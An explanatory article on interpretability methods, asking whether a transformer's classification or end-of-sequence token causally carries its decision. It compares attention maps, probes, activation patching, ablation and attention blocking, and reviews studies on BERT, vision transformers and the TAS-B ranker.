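# Testing whether classification and end-of-sequence tokens carry a model's decision: activation patching, ablation and attention blocking

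## Where a transformer's decision is read out

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each item. Users often want one answer for the whole sequence, such as whether a review is favourable, how well a document fits a query, or which animal a photograph shows. Many transformers take that answer from the vector at a single position. In models where every item can draw on every other, this is usually the position of a classification token, written [CLS], which the software adds to every input. In models that work from left to right, it is usually the last position, which often holds an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, a special token that marks the end of the input.

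People readily say that the token at the output position carries the model's decision, because the answer is read out there. Researchers have supported this claim with visualizations of attention and with small classifiers trained on the token's internal vectors, but neither method changes anything in the network. The claim is about cause and effect, so testing it requires overwriting the token's vector, or cutting the connections to it, while the network runs. Some results of such experiments follow from the network's architecture alone and are easy to mistake for discoveries.

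### From tokens to an answer

The items in the sequence are tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images with the vision transformer (ViT), whose tokens are square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Both models turn each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in their base versions, and add a vector that encodes the token's position.

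The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in those base versions. Each position keeps a running vector, called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

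A layer has two steps. In the attention step, position $i$ collects material from other positions. Each position $j$ supplies a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is its residual stream and $W_V$ is a learned matrix, and position $i$ receives a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 over $j$. The layer computes them by comparing a query vector at $i$ with a key vector at each $j$. If a [CLS] token put weight 0.7 on "dreadful" and 0.3 on "film", its $r$ would be 0.7 times the value vector for "dreadful" plus 0.3 times the value vector for "film". The layer multiplies $r_i$ by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at $i$. It runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. In the other step, a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector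 separately, so information can pass between positions only through attention.

The output head is the transformer's final component and is distinct from its attention heads. In a classifier, it is usually one matrix with a row for each class. Multiplying a vector by this matrix gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The readout position is the position whose final-layer vector is used in this multiplication. Researchers often track the logit difference, one answer's logit minus another's, because it measures how strongly the output favours one answer over the other.

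### Why [CLS], and why the last token

In BERT every position can attend to every other, so a token placed anywhere could gather information from the whole input. Devlin and colleagues put [CLS] at the start of every input and feed only its final vector $C$ to the classifier, which computes $\text{softmax}(CW^T)$. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a labelled task, adds only the matrix $W$ but also adjusts all the old weights. If [CLS] carries a verdict on a film review, that verdict comes from fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues warn that $C$ is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before then, because pre-training shaped it to predict whether one sentence follows another.

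ViT also uses a classification token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) note in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* that the token therefore needs attention to form any representation of the class.

In a left-to-right model such as GPT, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A token at the front would therefore be useless for reading out a decision, because its vector would be the same whatever text followed. Only the last position can draw on the whole input, and Rastogi (2026) gives this as the reason for reading from it in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues had already read from the last position with the first GPT, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They added a start and an end token to each input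 and passed the final vector at the last position to a linear layer.

Later models keep the arrangement. The text encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) append an EOS token and use its last-layer vector to represent the text. The same work includes rerankers, models that score how well a document answers a query, and these compare the likelihood of "yes" and "no" as the next token. For a version that also handles images, *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) gives the score as

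$$\sigma\big((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})^{\top} h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden state, the two $w$ are rows of the output matrix, and $\sigma$ maps the logit difference inside it to a value between 0 and 1. Within that difference, only $h$ varies with the input. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, has a text encoder of the same kind, whose sentence vector *TuneVLSeg* (2024) describes as the final EOS vector after a linear projection. Although the EOS vector in a text encoder can draw on every token, *Causal2Vec* (2025) points to findings that it depends heavily on the tokens near the end.

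The main alternative is average pooling, which gives the head the mean of the final vectors at all positions. With 196 patches, each supplies 1/196 of the head's input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results from averaging the patches in ViT, but traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, averaging worked about as well as the classification token. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also found little difference between the two methods.

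For text, whether it is better to read a single token or an average over tokens seems to vary with the model and the length of the input. Rastogi fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to pick among listed answers to questions about a text, reading each question and each option either at its last token or as an average over its tokens. With left-to-right attention, the last token was slightly more accurate on datasets the model had not trained on, 78.0% to 76.8%. With attention in both directions, accuracy fell for both methods, and averaging led by 70.7% to 66.2%. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token representations degrade sharply as inputs grow longer, while *LMK > CLS* (2026) reports that [CLS] works better than averaging on short texts. Classification therefore does not in itself require one token to hold the decision. Training a network to give its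 answer at [CLS] forces the answer to be there in the final layer, but does not determine where it is in earlier layers.

Some systems combine readouts. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) joins the [CLS] vector to the average of the patch vectors and trains a classifier on the pair. For SigLIP 2, an image model without a [CLS] token, it replaces the [CLS] vector with the output of a learned attention-pooling step. The readout can also change when the same encoder is used for another purpose. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), CLIP's training concentrates on the end-of-text token's vector, but the image generator Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of all tokens, including padding.

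### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a token carries the decision can mean at least three things. We can separate them by looking at the vectors after some layer $\ell$. Let $c$ be the vector at the readout position, and $O$ the vectors at all other positions. The remaining layers and the head compute the output from both, as a function $F_\ell(c, O)$.

- The decision is decodable from the token if a simple function of $c$ alone predicts it.
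- The output depends on the token if changing $c$, with $O$ left as it was, changes $F_\ell(c, O)$.
- The output depends on the token exclusively if nothing else matters from that layer on, so that $F_\ell(c, O)$ stays the same whichever ordinary input supplied $O$.

A class can be decoded from a vector even when the model's output does not depend on that vector. Vilas and colleagues took the final vectors of the image patches in one ViT and multiplied them by the class matrix that the model applies to [CLS]. The correct class scored highest for 60.73% of the patches. None of those vectors enters the head, so the output cannot depend on them at that stage. Vilas and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on every position and layer. At some inner layers, these classifiers decoded the class more accurately than the model's class matrix did. But when the researchers removed patches step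 by step, the classifiers' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's answer.

A model's output can depend on the [CLS] vector without depending on it alone. For example, a hypothetical cat-or-dog classifier might have a logit difference, cat minus dog, of +4 on picture A and −4 on picture B. Copying the [CLS] vector after layer 6 from the run on A into the run on B might then raise B's difference to +1. This moves the output by five of the eight units that separate the pictures, so the output depends on the copied vector. It falls three units short of A's result, so B's other positions still affect the output. A probe trained on [CLS] at layer 6 might score 99% in this network without revealing the other positions' effect.

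### What each method can establish

The tools for studying a readout position bear on different claims.

- An attention map displays the weights $A_{ij}$, most often those from the readout position to all the others. It indicates where material could have come from but establishes none of the three claims, because the value vectors may contain nothing relevant and later layers may make no use of the sum.
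- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the correct class or the model's answer, from an internal vector. It addresses decodability only.
- Activation patching, or a swap, copies an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. Any change shows dependence, and a complete change to the other input's answer, across many varied pairs, is evidence of exclusive dependence.
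- Path patching is a swap in which the copied activation may act only along a chosen route, for instance from [CLS] in one layer to a single attention head in a later one. It tests dependence on that route.
- Ablation overwrites an activation with a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as zeros, the dataset average, or the value from another randomly chosen input. It tests dependence, with the complication that the replacement may itself disturb the network.
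- Attention blocking prevents chosen positions from reading chosen other positions, in some or all layers. It tests dependence on those connections, and if the answer survives when the readout position can read nothing else after layer $\ell$, then $c$ at that layer was enough to produce it.

### What the wiring guarantees

After the last layer, a head with a single readout position receives only $c$. The function $F_\ell(c, O)$ therefore reduces to $h(c)$, where $h$ is the head. Two results follow without any experiment.

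Copying the final readout vector from a run on input A into a run on input B makes the output $h(c_A)$, which is exactly the model's output for A. This holds for every pair of inputs and every network whose head reads only this vector, even one with random weights. A last-layer swap that always transfers the answer is therefore a useful check on the code, but it provides no evidence about how the network works.

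Overwriting the final readout vector with a constant $k$ makes every input produce $h(k)$, and therefore the same answer. On a test set with equally many examples of each class, that answer is right for only one class, so accuracy is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1% for 1,000 classes. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) overwrote [CLS] with zeros throughout DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes fell from 73.2% to 0.1%, and overwriting with the dataset average also left 0.1%. They take this as a sign that the content of [CLS] is specific to each image, which must be true of any vector that supports 73.2% accuracy. But their replacement covered the final layer too, so the classifier received the same vector for every image and accuracy had to fall to 0.1%.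 The result therefore gives no information about what [CLS] held in the middle layers.

Before the first layer, [CLS] is the same vector for every input, so swapping it there changes nothing. The same is true of an EOS token if the two inputs have the same length or the model does not add position to the starting vectors. In any network of this type, the effect of a swap must therefore go from none before the first layer to complete after the last.

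In a model that reads its decision from [CLS], no other position can affect the output after the last layer's attention step. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) points out that such a model needs only the attention weights belonging to [CLS] in that layer. Vilas and colleagues note that the last MLP can influence the answer through the image patches only in a model with average pooling.

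These guarantees no longer hold when the head takes input from more than one position. With average pooling over $N$ positions, swapping one final vector changes the head's input by only $1/N$ of the difference between the two vectors. If the final [CLS] vector $c$ is concatenated with the patch average $m$, a linear head's logits are $W_1 c + W_2 m + b$. Swapping $c$ replaces the first term, while the second still comes from the original image.

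Swapping the readout position's vector between the first layer and the last has no guaranteed result, because later layers still read from the other positions, which hold information from the original input. In BERT or ViT, those positions can also attend to the swapped vector and pass its information back to the readout position in a later layer. In a left-to-right model whose readout position is last, no other position can attend to it, so the swap affects the output only through that position's own residual stream. Experiments have to determine at which layer the decision reaches the readout position, which positions it comes from, and whether those positions still hold enough of it afterwards to change the answer.

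## What attention maps show about special tokens

Attention weights are the easiest place to look for where a readout position gets its information, because the network already computes them. For one attention head and one input, the weights form a square table with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. The [CLS] row holds the weights that [CLS] gives to every position, and the [CLS] column holds the weights that every position gives to [CLS].

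Only the [CLS] row of an attention map is relevant to what [CLS], the readout position, gathers. Large weights throughout the [CLS] column mean that many positions draw on [CLS], which can affect the answer only if those positions pass information back to [CLS] in a later layer.

Researchers still use these attention weights as evidence about decisions. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a small network to turn BERT's attention patterns involving [CLS] into a score for each word's importance, on the grounds that [CLS] gathers task-relevant information across the layers. The network is trained to match human rationales, which are the words people marked as reasons for a label. A good fit would therefore show that attention helps predict which words people mark, but these may not be the words that influenced the model's decision.

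### The separator token in BERT

BERT's inputs contain another special token, the separator [SEP], which closes each segment of text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens through pre-trained BERT and recorded the attention weights in all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to [SEP]. [SEP] occurs twice in each extract, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in the early layers attended more to [CLS], and those in the deepest layers attended more to periods and commas.

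Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to collect must still put its weight somewhere. They found that heads with a recognizable function attended to [SEP] when the function did not apply. In one head in layer 8, the direct objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They also found evidence against another explanation, that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other positions to read, as people say [CLS] does. A position that builds a summary should attend broadly over the segment, but more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP].

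They then computed gradients, which measure how fast BERT's training loss changes when one attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the gradients for that attention become very small. Slightly changing one of these weights by itself therefore barely affects the output, even though [SEP] dominates the attention map. The loss came from guessing masked words, and the model had not been fine-tuned, so the result does not directly concern a classification decision.

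### Large weights on small vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) explained how a token can receive a lot of attention but have little effect. Position $j$ contributes the product $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ to position $i$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. An attention map shows only $A_{ij}$, so Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the whole product.

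Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at [CLS] collects from three positions and that vectors have only two components.

| Source | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| "dreadful" | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| "film" | 0.05 | (2, 0) | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 |

The head adds (0.18, 0.60) to the residual stream at [CLS]. [SEP] has 80% of the attention weight but contributes the least, while "dreadful" contributes 7.5 times as much with less than a fifth of the weight.

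The same example helps explain the gradient result. The gradient of a loss with respect to $A_{ij}$ is $g_i \cdot f(x_j)$, where $g_i$ is the loss's gradient with respect to the head's output at $i$, so it tends to be small when $f(x_j)$ is short. Raising the weight on [SEP] by 0.1 with the other weights fixed would change the head's output by only 0.01. But softmax weights sum to 1, so one cannot change alone. Shifting 0.1 of weight from [SEP] to "dreadful" would change the output by about 0.4. Small gradients are therefore good evidence that [SEP] supplies little, but they do not show that the weight on [SEP] is unimportant, because that weight would otherwise go to the words.

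Kobayashi and colleagues found that special tokens in pre-trained BERT tended to have shorter transformed vectors where they received larger attention weights. Multiplying the two generally gave a small contribution, as the no-op reading requires. Across 992 sequences from Clark and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.34 for [CLS], against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The lengths varied enough to affect these contributions, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head in layer 2.

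They also tried the measure on a German-to-English translation model and compared the results with human word alignments. Picking the source word that contributed the longest vector gave an alignment error of 25.0 in the best layer, against 29.8 for picking the word with the largest attention weight. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which tended to get a large weight but have a short vector.

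A vector's length is still an imperfect guide to its effect, because later layers may be sensitive to a short vector in one direction and insensitive to a long one in another. Kobayashi and colleagues also averaged over all receiving positions, so their BERT results describe columns of the attention table. These results suggest that [CLS] passes little to other positions in pre-trained BERT, but they don't show what [CLS] collects or what changes with fine-tuning.

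Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a position that attracts more attention than its content seems to warrant. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a figure of almost 80% for the share of attention that goes to the start token in the largest Llama 3 model, and describes the no-op account as a common interpretation. A start token in a left-to-right model holds nothing from the prompt, so the attention it receives cannot be a sign that it stores information about the input. For BERT's special tokens, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) still gives the no-op explanation. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) offers a related explanation, that sinks limit how much the positions mix with one another.

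The no-op reading is not the only possible explanation. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a small model in which every token after [SEP] attends only to [SEP] and picks up a common tag from it. A second attention layer then uses these tags to compute an average. An attention map of the first layer would look like a no-op, with all the weight on [SEP], even though the model needs the tag to do its task. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work arguing that sinks hold global information that shapes a model's output. In pre-trained BERT, the short vectors favour the no-op account, but attention weights alone cannot distinguish it from tagging.

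### What the readout position attends to

Clark and colleagues separately measured the entropy of attention from [CLS], which is low when attention falls on a few tokens and high when it spreads over many. In most layers, attention from [CLS] was about as focused as attention from other positions, but in the last layer its entropy averaged 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens. They linked this to BERT's pre-training on pairs of passages, for which it helps to collect information from the whole input at [CLS].

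Attention maps are stranger in fine-tuned classifiers, which make their decision at [CLS]. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks, including classifying sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They had expected some columns of heavy attention to correspond to nouns, verbs or negations that mattered to the task, but nearly all belonged to [CLS] or [SEP], with [CLS] prominent in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones. In the last layer, [CLS] itself attended most to [SEP] on four of the tasks, including film reviews, and to punctuation on the other three.

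The map alone doesn't show that the model, which is 92% accurate on film reviews, bases its decision mainly on a separator. There are at least three possible explanations for the weights. The words could contribute most of the content despite their smaller weights, as "dreadful" does in the example above. Fine-tuning could have led the separator's vector to hold useful information. Or the decision could already be at [CLS] before the last layer, leaving little for that layer's heads to add.

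The last possibility reflects a general limit of attention maps, which show only the weights behind what a layer adds to the residual stream, not what the stream already holds. If [CLS] acquired the decision in layer 8, it could attend only to [SEP] in layer 12 without losing that decision. Kovaleva and colleagues did not measure vector lengths, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not study fine-tuned models, so their results together do not settle which explanation is right.

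Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled attention heads by giving every token in the input the same weight, $1/L$ for an input of $L$ tokens. Some heads were useful, but on every task disabling certain others improved the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer added 3.2 points on the task with the smallest dataset of the seven, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two heads in pre-trained BERT had seemed to link words by their roles in an event, but disabling either one in the fine-tuned models did not reduce accuracy on any task.

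So a head can have a striking or even meaningful attention pattern that the model does not need. The experiment provides less evidence about [CLS], because it changed the weights for every receiving position at once. A disabled head also still mixes information from the whole input, so if disabling it does no harm, the model does not need the head's learned weights but may still need its connections.

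### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began in 2019 with studies of models that had no classification token. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly examined classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors and passes it to the classifier. This resembles the [CLS] row of attention weights in BERT's last layer, but BERT has 12 sets of weights there instead of one, and a residual stream that carries information past them. Attention weights should therefore be at least as likely to explain outputs in these simpler classifiers as in any other model.

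Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different outputs. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged only 0.37. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave essentially the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either one is misleading.

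Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that trained parts of the model compute attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text. They also argued that finding another explanation does not make the original false, since attention may provide one explanation among several. On their view, a fair adversary would be a complete model that computes different weights and still makes the same predictions.

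Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded in training such adversarial models. On film reviews, one had an F1 score, a measure combining precision and recall, of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. They then gave each model's weights to a simpler classifier that processes every word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. They concluded that ordinary training gives attention some real information about which words matter, but conceded that the adversaries are a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful account. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) altered the weights in trained text classifiers and reached a position between the two, finding that attention predicts importance, but noisily.

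For special tokens, the most useful finding is an incidental one from Jain and Wallace. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word on its own, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM's vectors had absorbed information from other words, so the weight on a word's position did not reflect that word alone. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make the same objection to attention weights generally. By BERT's last layer, 11 earlier layers have mixed information between positions. Heavy attention from [CLS] to the position of "dreadful" may therefore reflect information from anywhere in the input.

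Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention most firmly as a plausible account of a prediction, so their defence does not support the causal claim that [CLS] carries the decision. Their objection to detached weights is a bigger problem for their opponents, because it applies to interventions in general. Forcing a network to use values it would never compute can put it in an off-distribution state, an internal state unlike any it produces on ordinary inputs, and its behaviour there may reveal little about its behaviour in normal use.

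### Relays and background patches in image models

More recent work on images makes a stronger claim, that the classification token passes information between patches. In *FlowCut*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) sought to discard unneeded patches to speed up models that answer questions about pictures. To trace what they call information flow through the image encoder, they recorded each token's main source, given by the largest entry in its row of the attention map, and its main destination, given by the largest entry in its column.

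In the shallow layers, patches attended mostly to their neighbours and to [CLS], while [CLS] attended to patches all over the image. In deeper layers, both patches and [CLS] converged on a few distant patches, which Tong and colleagues call hubs. They argue that a patch in the shallow layers has little direct access to distant parts of the image, so [CLS] must have relayed the information that later directs the patch's attention there.

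The attention pattern permits a relay but does not require one. Information can also travel from neighbour to neighbour over several layers, and the small weights that the largest-entry rule discards can add up across many patches. Patches and [CLS] could also converge on the hubs without either influencing the other, if the hubs have key vectors that match most queries. The definition of flow also ignores value vectors. Tong and colleagues themselves found that some patches to which [CLS] attends strongly have remarkably small value vectors, so their pruning method combines attention with vector size and similarity to [CLS].

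With that method, the question-answering model LLaVA-1.5 kept an average of 96.0% of its original performance when only 64 of 576 patches were left, against 94.4% for the best earlier method. This is good evidence that the combined score finds dispensable patches, but it doesn't test the relay, because the experiments remove patches and leave [CLS] in place. A direct test would stop patches from reading [CLS] and measure what they lose.

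Similarity to [CLS] can also be a misleading guide to which patches show the object that the model has recognized. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch in a ViT trained on ImageNet by the cosine similarity between its final vector and the final [CLS] vector, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction. The high-scoring patches were mostly background. The top-scoring patch fell inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network scored in a similar way. The figure was 41.5% for a ViT with register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that stand for no part of the image.

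Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Masking the highest-scoring patches, which most resemble [CLS], did not reduce accuracy even when up to 70% of the image was masked, and in some cases raised it, by 1.2% in one example. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% instead reduced accuracy by up to 60%. Accuracy evidently depends on the image content of the patches that least resemble [CLS].

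Under their explanation, "lazy aggregation", information about the object spreads into the many background patches during training, and [CLS] uses those patches as a shortcut to represent the whole image. A separate experiment offers some support. Training a smaller ViT with attention restricted to small windows in every layer raised the share of top-scoring patches inside the object's box from 50.1% to 59.8%, although accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Long-range attention therefore contributes to the pattern.

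The masking result is better explained by information spreading than by the shortcut. If [CLS] relied on what the background patches contain, masking them should hurt performance. The shortcut is still possible in another form, since masking removes pixels before the first layer and a blank patch may still take in information about the object in later layers. The similarity between a background patch and [CLS] also doesn't show which way information moved. [CLS] may have received information from the patch, the patch may have received it from [CLS], or both may have received it from the object. Distinguishing these cases would require changing the vectors or connections inside the network while leaving the image unchanged.

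## Swapping the classification token in text rankers and classifiers

Activation patching inserts a vector that the network produced on another input, though that vector may never have occurred with the same neighbouring vectors. The method suits text rankers well because they output a single number, and adding one word to a document can change it.

### The procedure

The experimenter starts with two inputs that differ in one respect, and the experiment can only show where the model handles that difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome" and "Paris". Swapping activations between these prompts can show where the model handles the landmark, but not where it represents the language of the prompt, because both prompts are in English.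 To find that, the experimenter would pair the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation.

For a ranker, the pair might be two versions of a document, one of which has an extra word from the query and so scores higher. The versions need equal numbers of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the high-scoring version, saving the vector at every position and layer.
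2. Run it on the low-scoring version and record the score.
3. Run it on the low-scoring version again, but replace one vector, such as [CLS] at the start of layer 4, with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Repeat the third run for every layer and position of interest.

The usual measure is the share of the gap between the two scores that the swap closes:

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

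An effect of 0 means the swap left the score unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it produced the other version's full score. Effects can also fall below 0 or above 1. In an invented example, a six-layer ranker scores the two versions 100 and 104. A sweep over two positions might look like this, with layers numbered from 0.

| Where the swap happens | Score after swapping the added word | Effect | Score after swapping [CLS] | Effect |
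|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of layer 0 | 104.0 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 0.00 |
| Start of layer 2 | 103.0 | 0.75 | 100.2 | 0.05 |
| Start of layer 4 | 101.4 | 0.35 | 101.8 | 0.45 |
| Start of layer 5 | 100.4 | 0.10 | 103.2 | 0.80 |
| After layer 5 | 100.0 | 0.00 | 104.0 | 1.00 |

The architecture determines the first and last rows for any ranker that takes its score from [CLS], so only the rows in between provide information about a particular model. The added word starts with an effect of 1 because it is the only difference between the two versions.

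The measure becomes unstable when the two scores are close. If they were 100.00 and 100.02, a swap that raised the score by 0.10 would have an effect of 5, and a few such pairs could dominate an average. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026), a later study of gender bias in rankers, divides by $\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}$ instead. The swap above then has an effect of about 0.10, while a swap that closes three points of a four-point gap has an effect of 0.73 instead of 0.75.

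For classifiers, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the logit difference. Probabilities distort the comparison, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a swap that only damages the network tends to even out its outputs. This narrows the gap between the wrong answer's logit and the right answer's, which looks like partial recovery of the right answer. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

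### Restoring and corrupting

The swaps in the table restore the higher score by copying vectors from the high-scoring run into the low-scoring one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore a behaviour. An experimenter can also copy vectors from the low-scoring run into the high-scoring one, which they call noising, to test whether a vector is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

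Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. If an output requires both component A and component B, corrupting either one destroys the output, but restoring A alone does not recover it because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output, but corrupting A has no effect because B is still intact.

A [CLS] token in the middle layers can easily be in the second situation. In the invented ranker, restoring [CLS] at the start of layer 4 closed 45% of the gap. Suppose that corrupting it there lowers the better version's score only from 104 to 103.4, which is 15% of the gap. The loss is small because [CLS] can collect the information from the added word again in the two remaining layers.

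Corrupting [CLS] in the high-scoring run is equivalent to restoring every position except [CLS] in the low-scoring run. Both put the low-scoring [CLS] vector among the high-scoring version's other vectors at the start of layer 4, and everything after that point depends only on those vectors. The score of 103.4 therefore also shows that the other positions can close 85% of the gap without [CLS]. Restoring [CLS] alone closes 45%, and since the two figures add up to 130%, some of the information is available from either source. A total below 100% would mean that part of the effect needs both. If the output depended only on [CLS], restoring it would close the whole gap and restoring everything else would close none of it.

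Researchers often report patching in only one direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that papers claim to have found "the" mechanism for a behaviour after a successful patch, when patching other components might have worked equally well. It recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards addressing this problem.

Even a complete restoration provides little evidence about where the network computed the score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a vector copied from a late layer includes the results of all the earlier layers in its original run. If restoring [CLS] at layer 5 recovers the score, the relevant result had reached [CLS] by then, but the network may have computed it entirely at the word positions.

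### An added query term in TAS-B

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) adapted this procedure to rankers in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a bi-encoder with six layers and 12 attention heads per layer. A bi-encoder processes the query and the document separately. TAS-B represents each by a vector taken from [CLS], and the score is the dot product of the two vectors.

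The researchers wanted to find where TAS-B registers how often a query term occurs in a document. For example, for the query "average snowfall nyc", they took two copies of a document that states the average snowfall in New York, then added "snowfall" to the end of one and the filler word "a" to the end of the other. They did this for the 100 top-ranked documents for each of about 6,800 queries, and kept the 100 queries for which the added term changed the score most. They then patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one position at a time, always copying activations from the version they expected to score higher into the other. They sorted the positions into six types, including [CLS], the added term, earlier occurrences of the same term, and words unrelated to the query.

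In the early layers, the effect came from the added term and the earlier occurrences. It moved to [CLS] in layers 4 and 5, the last two. Chen and colleagues say the model reaches its decision there, and they note that some shift was expected because the score comes from [CLS]. The timing is informative because swapping [CLS] already has a clear effect at the start of layer 4, when two attention steps remain in which it could still collect the information from the words.

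The effect at the earlier occurrences was surprising because the two versions were supposed to differ only in the last word. Chen and colleagues suspected that TAS-B stores a term's frequency mostly at its first occurrence. When they added the term at the beginning of the document instead, the effect shifted entirely to the added term, which was consistent with this explanation. In a reverse version, they replaced every occurrence of a query term with the filler. Restoring the vectors at those positions recovered much of the lost score.

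Two reproductions appeared in 2025. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) used the original dataset and again found that [CLS] had the strongest effect in layer 5. In layer 4, they found a stronger effect for the added term than for [CLS], whereas the two were about level in the original results. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) also found that the information collected at [CLS] in layers 4 and 5.

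But van Marken and Petcu found that the original code had put the filler word in a different place than the paper described. This made the two versions differ at more than one position, which undermines the comparison between positions. With the filler in the right place, much of the effect of the earlier occurrences shifted to the added term. They also dropped the replacement experiment because only about 10% of the documents contained the chosen term, so most pairs were identical and the normalised effect was unreliable. The late move to [CLS] has therefore held up well, but the claim about first occurrences now has weaker support.

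Savolainen and colleagues extended the method to document length. Adding a single irrelevant word did not consistently lower the score, so they doubled each document's length with repetitions of "guantanamo" and compared it with a version that had padding in the same positions. In the later layers, the effect of the extra length again appeared at [CLS]. In tests on Spanish and Chinese documents, information about term frequency appeared in much the same places as in English.

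These results support the claim that TAS-B's score depends on [CLS] in its last two layers, but they do not establish that it depends on [CLS] alone. Chen and colleagues only restored the higher score, and did so one position at a time. Fifty unrelated words with an effect of 0.01 each could together account for half the gap, but the average effect for words of that type would be close to zero. Corrupting [CLS] at the start of layer 5 would have tested all the other positions together.

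The experiment also traces only the effect of the added word. A document about snowfall in New York scores well because of many features that both versions share, such as its topic, and swaps between the versions cannot show where the model represents those features.

### When the score does not come from [CLS]

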